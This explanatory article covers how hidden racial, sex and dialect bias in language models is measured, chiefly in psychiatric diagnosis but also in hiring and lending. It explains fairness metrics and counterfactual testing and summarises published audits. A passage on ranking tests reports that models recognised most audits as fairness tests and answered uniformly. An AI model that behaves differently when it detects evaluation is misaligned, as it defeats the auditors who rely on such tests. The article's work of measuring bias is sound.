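# Detecting and reducing hidden bias in language and multimodal models for specialised fields

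## What hidden bias is and how it enters a specialised model

Language models now process clinical notes, interview transcripts, job applications and loan files. Multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, can also process scans, voice recordings and video. Hidden bias, also called implicit bias, is an unstated, systematic shift in a model's output that nobody asked for. It is caused by a person's group, or by a cue to that group such as a name or dialect. These groups are mostly defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age that should not affect a decision unless they bear on the case. Each answer can look sensible on its own, so people can detect the shift only by comparing many answers.

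*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from psychiatry. An adolescent's family has noticed changes in his eating and mood. He has lost weight and appetite and has withdrawn from other people, but he denies any preoccupation with food. A short header gives his race, income and a few other facts. The header varies, but the clinical text below it stays the same. Across a set of ambiguous cases like this one, ten models (including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) answered "major depressive disorder" 25% of the time for White patients, 62% for Black patients and 71% for Latine patients. The cases have no agreed correct answer, so none of these rates is an error in itself, but the gap between them is a problem because the symptoms are the same.

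### How a general model becomes a specialised one

Developers build a specialised model in up to three steps. In pretraining, they adjust a network's weights until it predicts words well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller collection of data from the field, often labelled, such as notes paired with diagnoses. In prompting, the developer or user writes instructions without changing the weights, for instance telling the model to act as a clinical psychologist and rate a patient described in the prompt.

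Many "mental health models" are general models with a little adaptation. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 studies and found only 38 that used a model already trained on clinical or mental-health text. Even those models learned from very different kinds of text, such as Reddit posts about mental health for MentalBERT and hospital notes for BioClinicalBERT.

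Bias can enter at every step of building a specialised model, starting with pretraining on web text. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* describes 15,000 simulated heart patients that GPT-4 wrote across 15 conditions. Men were over-represented in 14 of the 15 relative to US prevalence, by 30% on average. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, to fill in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, as patients from different groups. In US survey data, Black adults average 3.24 and White adults 2.91. The simulated scores were 3.77 points too high for Black patients and 4.24 too high for White patients, which reversed the order of the two groups. Neither result separates the effect of pretraining text from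 that of the companies' later changes to the models, but both describe general models before anyone specialised them.

Clinical records bring their writers' views into a model. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, studied the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients at a large US medical centre. They used a language model to label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view, then calculated the share of negative sentences in each note. That share averaged 28% for patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis and 22% for patients with other diagnoses. Black patients had significantly higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis in a regression without this measure, but the association was no longer significant when the measure was added.

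Clinicians' attitudes may affect both the wording of the notes and the diagnosis, or sicker patients may get more negative notes. Valentine and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely because their labelling model refused to score some of the most explicit sentences, such as those about self-harm or assault, so the most severe material may have dropped out. But fewer than 1% of sentences went unlabelled at first, and most of those were fragments or jargon. The refusals therefore can't have removed much severe material, and severity remains a possible explanation. The distinction hardly matters for a model that learns from such notes, because the negative wording, the patient's race and the diagnosis occur together in the data and the model can learn the association.

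Bias can also enter through the labels a model learns from. Valentine and colleagues cite US studies in which Black patients are diagnosed with schizophrenia at two to four times the rate of White patients, and a long line of research attributes part of that gap to clinicians who mistake a mood disorder or a reaction to trauma for psychosis. If that research is right, a model trained to predict the recorded diagnosis scores best when it repeats the mistake, and testing it against the same records cannot reveal the error. Treatment records have the same weakness. *Differences in schizophrenia treatments by race and ethnicity* reports that Black, Asian and Hispanic patients with bipolar disorder or depression were more likely than White patients with those diagnoses to receive an antipsychotic. *Race-based biases in psychological distress and treatment judgments* offers some experimental evidence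 about the judgments behind such records. The mental health professionals in its small sample expected mental illness to distress Black people less than White people, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Labels drawn from social media don't come directly from clinicians, but they introduce a different selection bias. eRisk, a widely used dataset, labels Reddit users as depressed if they state plainly that they have been diagnosed with depression. Depressed people who never reached a doctor can't truthfully write that, so the healthy controls probably include too many people with poor access to care.

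Bias also enters when the training data has few or no examples from some groups. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and a group that supplies 3% of them has little influence on that average. Another standard dataset in this field, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, consists of 621 interviews with US military veterans and with volunteers who answered online advertisements in California. A model trained on it has had little chance to learn how an elderly immigrant, for example, describes low mood.

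Deleting the race or sex field does not close these routes, because a postcode, first name or dialect can act as a proxy that carries much of the same information. The quantity a model predicts can also be a proxy for the one that matters. The best-known example, which McCalla and colleagues recount, is Obermeyer's study of an algorithm that US health systems used to allocate extra care. The algorithm predicted future cost as a substitute for need, so it ranked Black patients lower than equally ill White patients.

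The little evidence here suggests that specialisation does not reduce the bias left by pretraining. In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), two psychologists scored 120 outputs from four models, and the medically focused one, a variant of Llama 3 called NewMes-15, showed the most racial bias. The study covered only one specialised model and ten patient cases, too little for a general rule. The psychologists also saw minimal bias in the diagnoses and much more in the treatment plans, so not every test finds the large diagnostic shifts in the opening case.

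### What the word "bias" covers

Researchers use "implicit" in two ways, which causes confusion. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, call bias explicit if the model reacts to a stated identity ("Hispanic male") and implicit if it reacts to an indirect signal (the name Jose). McCalla and colleagues call bias implicit if a demographic cue shifts the diagnosis although nobody told the model to weigh identity. This second sense is broader and matches the definition of hidden bias above. It includes the case of the adolescent with weight loss, even though the header states his race. Explicit bias is then bias that appears openly in the output, such as a claim that one group is less trustworthy, or that the model was told to apply. Jia, Wen and colleagues, in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, note that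 models can pass tests for explicit bias and still keep associations that might influence medical judgment.

The type of cue affects what a bias test detects. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of ADHD symptoms and had it assign each to one of two genders. Its answers generally leaned towards women when the options were "women" and "men", but were much less skewed when the options were first names. They suspect that the explicit gender words trigger the model's bias-mitigation training, which then overcorrects.

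A second distinction is between bias as a measured shift and bias as unfairness. A shift is measured against a reference point, which Wang and colleagues say can be either an ideal that people choose, such as equal treatment of all groups, or an empirical distribution, such as census or survey figures. The same result can match one and be far from the other. When Wang's team asked GPT-4o-mini to invent profiles of people from names, it made 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women politically liberal. This is nearly equal treatment of men and women, but it is a wildly inaccurate description of Americans. Whether a shift is also unfair depends on a further judgment, which no statistic can settle, about whether the difference has a good reason and whom it harms.

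### When a patient's group should matter

In medicine there is often a good reason for a model's output to differ between two patients, so equal treatment does not always mean identical output. An attribute is clinically relevant if, given everything else in the record, it changes the probability of a condition or the right treatment for it. Pregnancy and recent childbirth change both. Relevance also comes in degrees. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asks models, for each case, both whether the patient's gender is relevant to the diagnosis and whether it is necessary.

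Keough reproduces national estimates from US survey data that put the prevalence of depression at 10.4% for women and 5.5% for men, or odds of 0.116 and 0.058. If a man and a woman have identical symptoms, and those symptoms are equally strong evidence of depression in both sexes, then by Bayes' rule this difference in base rates justifies giving the woman about twice the man's odds of depression. A model that gave her ten times his odds would be exaggerating a real difference.

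The same reasoning counts against the models in the opening case. Average PHQ-8 scores for White, Black and Hispanic adults are within about a third of a point of one another on a 24-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from 25% to 62% or 71%. Fully defending the models would also require knowing the rates of anorexia in each group, but recorded rates are unreliable because clinicians have historically under-diagnosed anorexia in men and ethnic minorities.

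Men receive ADHD diagnoses roughly 1.6 to 2 times as often as women, so Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan reject a 50/50 gender split as the standard for an unbiased model and instead use the gender proportions from a clinical sample of 2,257 adults. I think this still doesn't settle what an unbiased model should produce, as they also acknowledge, because specialists dispute how much of the recorded gap reflects the disorder and how much reflects who gets referred.

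Psychiatry is a hard case for two reasons. First, laboratory tests can't confirm most of its diagnoses, so a clinician's judgment is usually the only "true" answer available. Agreement among practitioners often ranges from poor to moderate, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models* (2026). Second, people from different groups express the same illness differently. Men with depression often show irritability, aggression or substance use instead of the sadness and hopelessness that standard questionnaires measure. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) examines language models for a cultural version of this difference, in which some patients report bodily complaints and others report feelings. A model that has learned only one way of expressing distress will miss people who express it differently, even if their race or sex has no direct effect on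 its output.

### Five measures of fairness

The standard measures define these ideas precisely using three variables. A is a person's group, Y = 1 if the person has the condition, and Ŷ = 1 if the model flags them. The share of group a that the model flags is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).

- Demographic parity holds if the model flags the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Disparate impact turns that comparison into a ratio, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), with the less-selected group on top. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
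- Equal opportunity holds if the model detects the same share of true cases in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalized odds adds the same condition for false alarms: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. With X for the rest of the record and Ŷ(b) for the decision the model would have made had the person belonged to group b, it holds if P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = y | X = x, A = a) for every decision y.

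Counterfactual fairness suits language models because anyone can run a model on two versions of a text that differ only in the patient's group, whereas nobody can observe the life that patient would have had in another group. The full definition is more demanding than this test. Had the patient belonged to another group, their school, job and neighbourhood might also have been different, but editing one word leaves those details unchanged.

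Suppose a model screens 100 people in each of two groups for depression.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed | 40 | 20 |
| Depressed and flagged | 32 | 12 |
| Not depressed | 60 | 80 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 12 | 8 |
| Flag rate | 44% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |

Demographic parity fails, with a disparate impact ratio of 20/44, or 0.45. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because depression is twice as common in group A, so a perfect model would flag 40% and 20% and also fail. Equal opportunity fails by 20 percentage points, which is a real problem because a depressed person in group B is twice as likely to go unnoticed (40% against 20%). Equalized odds fails because the true-positive and false-positive rates both differ between the groups. Accuracy is higher for group B, even though the model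 misses a larger share of its cases, because 80 of its 100 members are healthy and easy to classify correctly. A model that flagged nobody in group B would still be 80% accurate there, which is the accuracy group A gets now. Lowering the cut-off for group B would catch more of its cases, but the number of extra false alarms would depend on how well the model ranks cases above non-cases.

The table cannot show whether counterfactual fairness holds, because testing that requires rerunning each case with the group changed. A model might well pass that test if it misses group B's cases because they describe depression in unfamiliar words, rather than because of a label or name. The detection rates also depend on the "depressed" row being correct. If clinicians had overlooked ten more depressed people in group B, and the model had missed the same ten, its true detection rate there would be 12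 out of 30, or 40%, but the published figure would still be 60%.

### How often mental-health studies check

The evidence so far suggests that studies of language models for mental health rarely examine fairness between groups. The review by Bleuze and colleagues, published in JMIR AI in August 2026, covers 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions or rate their severity from real text. Two-thirds of the studies drew on social media, and nearly three-quarters concerned depression. Although 164 mention some issue of bias or clinical usefulness, the most common data problem, raised in 60 papers, is class imbalance, meaning too few examples from depressed people relative to healthy ones. A researcher can fix that completely without learning anything about race or sex. Only 5 papers raise fairness between groups, and only some of those report results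 by group.

The review is limited because it leaves out preprints, most of its studies used older models from the BERT family, and one author extracted the data. Practice may have improved since 2024. But most of these studies can't be checked for bias afterwards, because the papers don't describe the people in the data. Of the papers reviewed, 122 omit even the number of participants, 43 give some demographic information, 32 give sex or gender, and 11 give race, ethnicity or cultural background.

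## Counterfactual testing: changing the patient's identity and nothing else

Anyone with access to a model can test it for hidden bias, even if the published studies of it give no results by group. The usual test compares the model's decisions on two versions of a case that differ only in a cue to the patient's group, such as a name or the word "Black". The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decision changes. McCalla and colleagues tested eating-disorder diagnoses this way. Economists test employers the same way by sending out fictitious job applications under different names.

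### Running the test

Testers begin by choosing cases in which the patient's group should not affect the answer. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a test for clinical agents, which are models that work through a case in steps: triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They listed in advance the combinations of attribute and task where a difference could be clinically defensible, and excluded those from any claim of bias.

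The difficulty of the cases also matters, because a cue is unlikely to change an obvious answer. One study's main agent was given 16 cases ten times each with nothing changed, and it made the same decision all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action. A cue is most likely to change the decision in the other 21. A test built from clear cases will therefore find little bias in most models, and one built from borderline cases will overstate how often a cue matters in ordinary practice.

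The description of the patient's identity should take the same form in every version. In this test, the agents read a one-line description with fixed slots for race, sex, age, insurance and English proficiency, and the line has the same number of words whichever group it names. An earlier design changed the form of the line along with the patient's English proficiency, so either change could have caused an agent to answer differently.

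All other text has to stay the same, and testers can get this wrong without noticing. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rate job applications under names that suggest different races, then reworded the instructions to see whether the results held. With one new wording, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the schedule that matched names to applications had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two groups on the same applications, the wording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

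The tester then runs each version in a separate session, so that the model can't see one while answering the other, and uses the same settings as the system people will use. For yes-or-no decisions, the tester calculates the flip rate and the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two versions. For ratings, the tester calculates the difference between the averages.

An audit usually makes many comparisons, and about one in twenty will look significant at the 5% level even if the model treats everyone alike. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36, so they could expect almost two false alarms. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/36. It finds the largest p-value that falls below its threshold, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. In lending,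 the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White applicants, with a standard error of 0.015. That gives a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. For a single result among the 36 to pass alone, its p-value must be below 0.0014, and the lending result was not significant after the correction.

### Word associations and dialect

The simplest cue is a label such as "Black woman". Companies train their models to be careful around such labels, so researchers looked for less direct tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two names or labels after each. For a test of gender and school subjects,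 the score is

bias = N(girl, humanities) / N(girl) + N(boy, science) / N(boy) − 1

where N(girl) is the number of subjects that the model paired with "girl" and N(girl, humanities) is how many of those were humanities. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In a typical reply, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and gave "boy" the reverse, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

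*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (PNAS, 2025) reported that eight models from 2023 and 2024 showed stereotyped associations on 19 of the 21 topics tested. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. On one of them, it correctly said it lacked the information to answer 98% of the ambiguous questions. But in the association test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

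A high score doesn't mean that a model will treat people differently. The task forces a choice, and words like "black" and "dark" also have meanings unrelated to people. Scores were lower, though still above zero, when names of African origin replaced the colour words.

The scores can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 15 topics with and without a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.46 both times) hardly changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, but they are different models, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning.

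Jia and colleagues filled the test with medical terms and found an average score of 0.61 for race across ten models. Reasoning did not significantly reduce the score. They also found that a model's associations predicted its choices in a follow-up task. But such tasks require the model to choose, for example, which of two patients is "adherent" and which is "resistant", a choice no clinician has to make.

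Bai and colleagues had used the same kind of task. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a White and a Black candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to give the White candidate the executive job. On 70 yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time, it showed only minimal differences between groups. Their explanation, taken from research on people, is that comparing two candidates brings out biases that judging them separately does not.

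Dialect is a more natural cue than a list of words. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". They also tested the model on tweets that did not match in meaning, which is less controlled but more realistic, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

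The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a passage written by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. When Hofmann's team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, but the dialect brought out only negative ones. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

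These models and percentages are now far out of date, but the method still matters because the same model passed a test that named the group and failed one that used the group's dialect.

### Different cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test whether labels, names and dialects are interchangeable as cues to a user's identity. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether their treatment was illegal, in cases where race and gender should make no difference. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

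The team signalled race in four ways. They also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "unknown" as an option, to see how strong each signal was. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

| Cue | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% |
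| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | An earlier chat by a Black user | under 2% | under 2% |

The type of cue affected the answers more than the group it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much adding a cue to a prompt changed the answer. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only 0.66. The shifts caused by dialect were the least similar to those caused by other cues.

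Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which race the model favoured, and the same was true of gender. A tester who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, though the majority is not necessarily right. With so many prompts, very small differences can also count as opposite results, and names and conversation histories mostly produced Black and White outcomes that were close to equal. The finding is a reason to distrust a small effect from one cue, but it does not overturn large effects.

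Different cues for race produce different results partly because they also change other features of the prompt. Dialect changes the grammar and lowers the reading level of a request, while an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and changes its subject. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The race the model inferred also mattered more than the race the testers intended. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 when prompts were grouped by inferred race and by a non-significant $238 when they were grouped by intended race.

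The choice of cue should therefore depend on the text the model will receive in use. Hospital notes given to a summarising system will often label the patient's identity explicitly, while a chatbot for patients will receive cues through dialect and past conversations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

Personal traits are another kind of indirect cue. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) adapts BBQ, a well-known benchmark in which a short story describes two people and a question asks, say, which of them is forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't include enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". BBQ names the groups the people belong to ("the old man"), while ImplicitBBQ calls the people Person A and Person B and adds a trait that suggests a group, such as wrinkles or praying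 namaz. The team asked 110 people which group each of 140 candidate traits suggested and kept the 60 traits on which respondents substantially agreed. No trait for race met this standard, so the benchmark doesn't cover race.

The bias score for ambiguous questions is the share that the model answers with something other than "unknown", multiplied by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype on a scale from −1 to 1. Across eight open-weight models, the average score was 0.05 when questions named groups explicitly and 0.31 when they used traits as indirect cues. With indirect cues, caste had the highest average score, at 0.60, followed by socioeconomic status at 0.43.

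The gap arises because the models declined to answer far more often when groups were named explicitly. They correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time with explicit groups, but only 27% of the time with traits. When they did pick an answer, they were about equally stereotyped in both cases. Dividing the average bias scores by the share of questions they answered (13% and 73%) gives a lean of about 0.4 for each, or roughly 70% stereotyped answers. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the gap, because the models almost always answered "unknown" when the traits were neutral, such as owning a blue pen.

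Some of the "implicit" cues come close to stating the trait. The cue for poverty, for example, was "is homeless". The pattern was also much weaker in three closed models, which Vedula and colleagues tested on a smaller sample of 600 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini fell slightly. However, all three models answered "unknown" less often.

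Explicit cues can bring out more bias than indirect ones. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five open-weight models to write self-descriptions as people from different groups. The texts were more stereotyped when the prompt used "a Hispanic woman" than when it used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". An explicit label may make a model more cautious when it judges someone but more likely to use stereotypes when it portrays them.

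### How often a model contradicts itself

A language model's output is usually partly random, so its decision can change even when the case does not. A flip rate therefore means little without the instability floor, which is the share of repeated runs on an unchanged input in which the model's decision changes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out exactly how the two are related for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p to one version of a case and q to the other, and the tester runs each version once. The decisions differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

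flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the first version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). These are the two floors, and their average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so

flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

The effect of the cue is q − p, but the flip rate includes only the square of that effect, so an effect of 10 percentage points adds just one percentage point to the flip rate.

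If a cue raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.6, the floors for the two versions are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. Adding the squared effect, 0.01, gives a flip rate of 0.50, the same as the first version's floor. A tester who measured only that floor, as many would, could not see the effect. If the cue instead raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, the flip rate is 0.38 and the first version's floor is 0.42, so the answer appears to flip less often when the patient's group changes than when nothing changes.

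The direction of the flips gives the effect away. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a test of 1,000 different cases should produce about 300 flips from "no" to "yes" (0.5 × 0.6) and 200 from "yes" to "no" (0.5 × 0.4). McNemar's test ignores the 500 pairs that agree and asks whether the others split evenly, as they should if the cue has no effect. Its statistic is

χ² = (300 − 200)² / (300 + 200) = 20

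A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a statistic of 20 corresponds to a p-value below 0.00001. With only 100 cases, the test would usually miss the same effect, because the expected split is 30 to 20, which gives a statistic of 2.

McNemar's test cannot detect a cue's effect if the cue makes "yes" more likely in half the cases and less likely in the other half, because the flips balance. Detecting that effect requires repeated runs of both versions of each case.

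In practice, the noise floor, the rate at which a model contradicts itself between identical runs, is large enough to matter. For the main agent, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 8.7% overall, 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care, and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 Mini). Those two are also the smallest models of known size, so size did not predict the floor. The figures for single actions are rough because there were only 16 cases.

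A small pilot shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions. This would have looked like a finding about race, but repeating the original description flipped 5. One prompt in the original set was sent with extra wording, which may have raised both counts.

Testers can reduce the floor by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. This removed all disagreement in three of four models on the team's own computer, but a model on a commercial server still gave conflicting answers 2.3% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures, because a cue that moves the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 then flips the decision every time, while one that moves it from 0.6 to 0.9 never does.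 Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise testing at the settings the real system uses, and reporting each flip rate beside the floors for the same action under both versions.

### Rating, ranking and the order of the list

The format of a test could also create or hide a bias. In FairFund-Bench (2026), a benchmark of charitable-aid decisions, Lukk found that models rated Black claimants 0.090 points higher than White claimants when they saw one appeal at a time. When the same models ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower. This would fit the idea that comparison brings out hidden bias.

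Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three closed ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). Each application appeared under 40 names, and the models rated it, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it in a group of four.

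The reversal did not appear. In hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The models did rate Black applicants about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale in hiring and lending, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see this as a small, consistent advantage.

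A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. To check this, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. The disparity in Lukk's rankings was below 0.10, so the researchers added 12,000 more places in the hiring rankings and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. In hiring, the data ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's.

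The order of the list had at least as large an effect as any applicant's race or gender. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. These estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more. But a tester who always lists the White applicant first could easily mistake the order effect for racial bias, so the order has to vary.

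Models also detect when they are being tested. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby, so the equal ranks don't necessarily show fairness. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, whether the applications differed by name or by hobby. The figure fell to 2% when the four applications differed in quality, so all the ranking results come from these sets, where the test is disguised.

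These are the newest models in any of the tests described here, and the result is reassuring about names in these three tasks, but it may not extend to other cues. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 recognised a Black user from the name in at most about a third of cases. A model that doesn't connect a name with a race can't react to the race, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models made that connection.

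### Whether swapping a word changes a person's race

Some scholars argue that no edit to a text can reveal how a model would treat the same person if they were of another race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this argument about detecting discrimination in 2019, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart applied a similar one to machine learning in 2021. A counterfactual test changes race, holds everything else fixed and attributes any difference in the model's output to race. That makes sense only if race can be separated from the rest of a person's life. If race is a social category, then where people live, how they grew up and how institutions treat them are part of belonging to a race. A test that holds all of these fixed changes only a word or a skin colour, which is much less than what people mean by race when they worry about racism.

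Two psychiatric notes might differ only in the patient's race and both record that the patient distrusts doctors. That distrust may be a reasonable response to past treatment for one patient and a sign of paranoia for the other. A model that gives both the same diagnosis passes the counterfactual test but may still be wrong about one of them. Keeping the rest of the text identical also removes differences that exist in real records, such as more negative wording about some patients, and bias may reach the model through those differences.

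Bellibatlu and colleagues respond with a narrower claim. They write that swapping a descriptor tests whether that string of text affects a model's output, and is not a causal counterfactual. Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar view from their results, and treat apparent effects of race as responses to particular signals. The narrower claim is enough to establish a fault without a theory of race. If a model changes a diagnosis because the header contains the word "Black", and the word has no clinical bearing on the case, the model is at fault.

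The narrower claim is less useful when a test finds nothing. Vohra and Ravikiran found that 40 names had little or no effect on five models, which does not show that those models treat Black and White applicants equally. Testers also still need some view of what race is to decide which signals count. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American English, yet its answers differed more between the two dialects than the other models' answers did. This counts as hidden bias under the definition used here because the dialect is a cue to race and the people who write in it are affected, even if the model does not infer their race.

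## What counterfactual tests have found in psychiatric and other medical decisions

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 changed the patient's race and sex, kept the clinical facts the same, and got opposite results. In McCalla and colleagues' study of eating disorders, all ten model configurations showed racial bias, and race shifted the diagnosis by tens of percentage points on average. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made 1,386 comparisons between patients in pain and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Results in other medical audits range from no effect to one model changing 72% of its answers when the researchers added a line about the patient's race or language.

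### Eating disorders

McCalla and colleagues wrote 192 patient descriptions, one for every combination of two sexes, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, high or low income, fluent or limited English, and urban or non-urban home. They combined each description with a clear case of anorexia nervosa and an ambiguous one, and wrote each case in three styles, which made 1,152 vignettes. They tested a cheaper and a more capable model from each of the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to reply with a single diagnosis and no explanation. Most of the answers date from October 2025, when the set of models was already somewhat dated, since it included GPT-3.5 and left out GPT-5.

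In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.57 times as high for Latine patients. These figures are not ratios of probabilities, because the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For example, if an event has a 20% chance, multiplying its odds by 6.09 raises the chance to 60%, and multiplying them by 9.57 raises it to 71%. The paper describes the first result as "over 6 times more likely", which is misleading because the actual rates were 62% for Black patients and 25% for White patients, a factor of 2.5.

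Asian patients, by contrast, received an anorexia diagnosis in 46% of ambiguous cases, compared with 25% for White patients. Income and English proficiency had smaller effects. For example, 46% of low-income patients received a depression diagnosis, compared with 40% of high-income patients. Age and whether patients lived in an urban or rural area made no significant difference to depression diagnoses.

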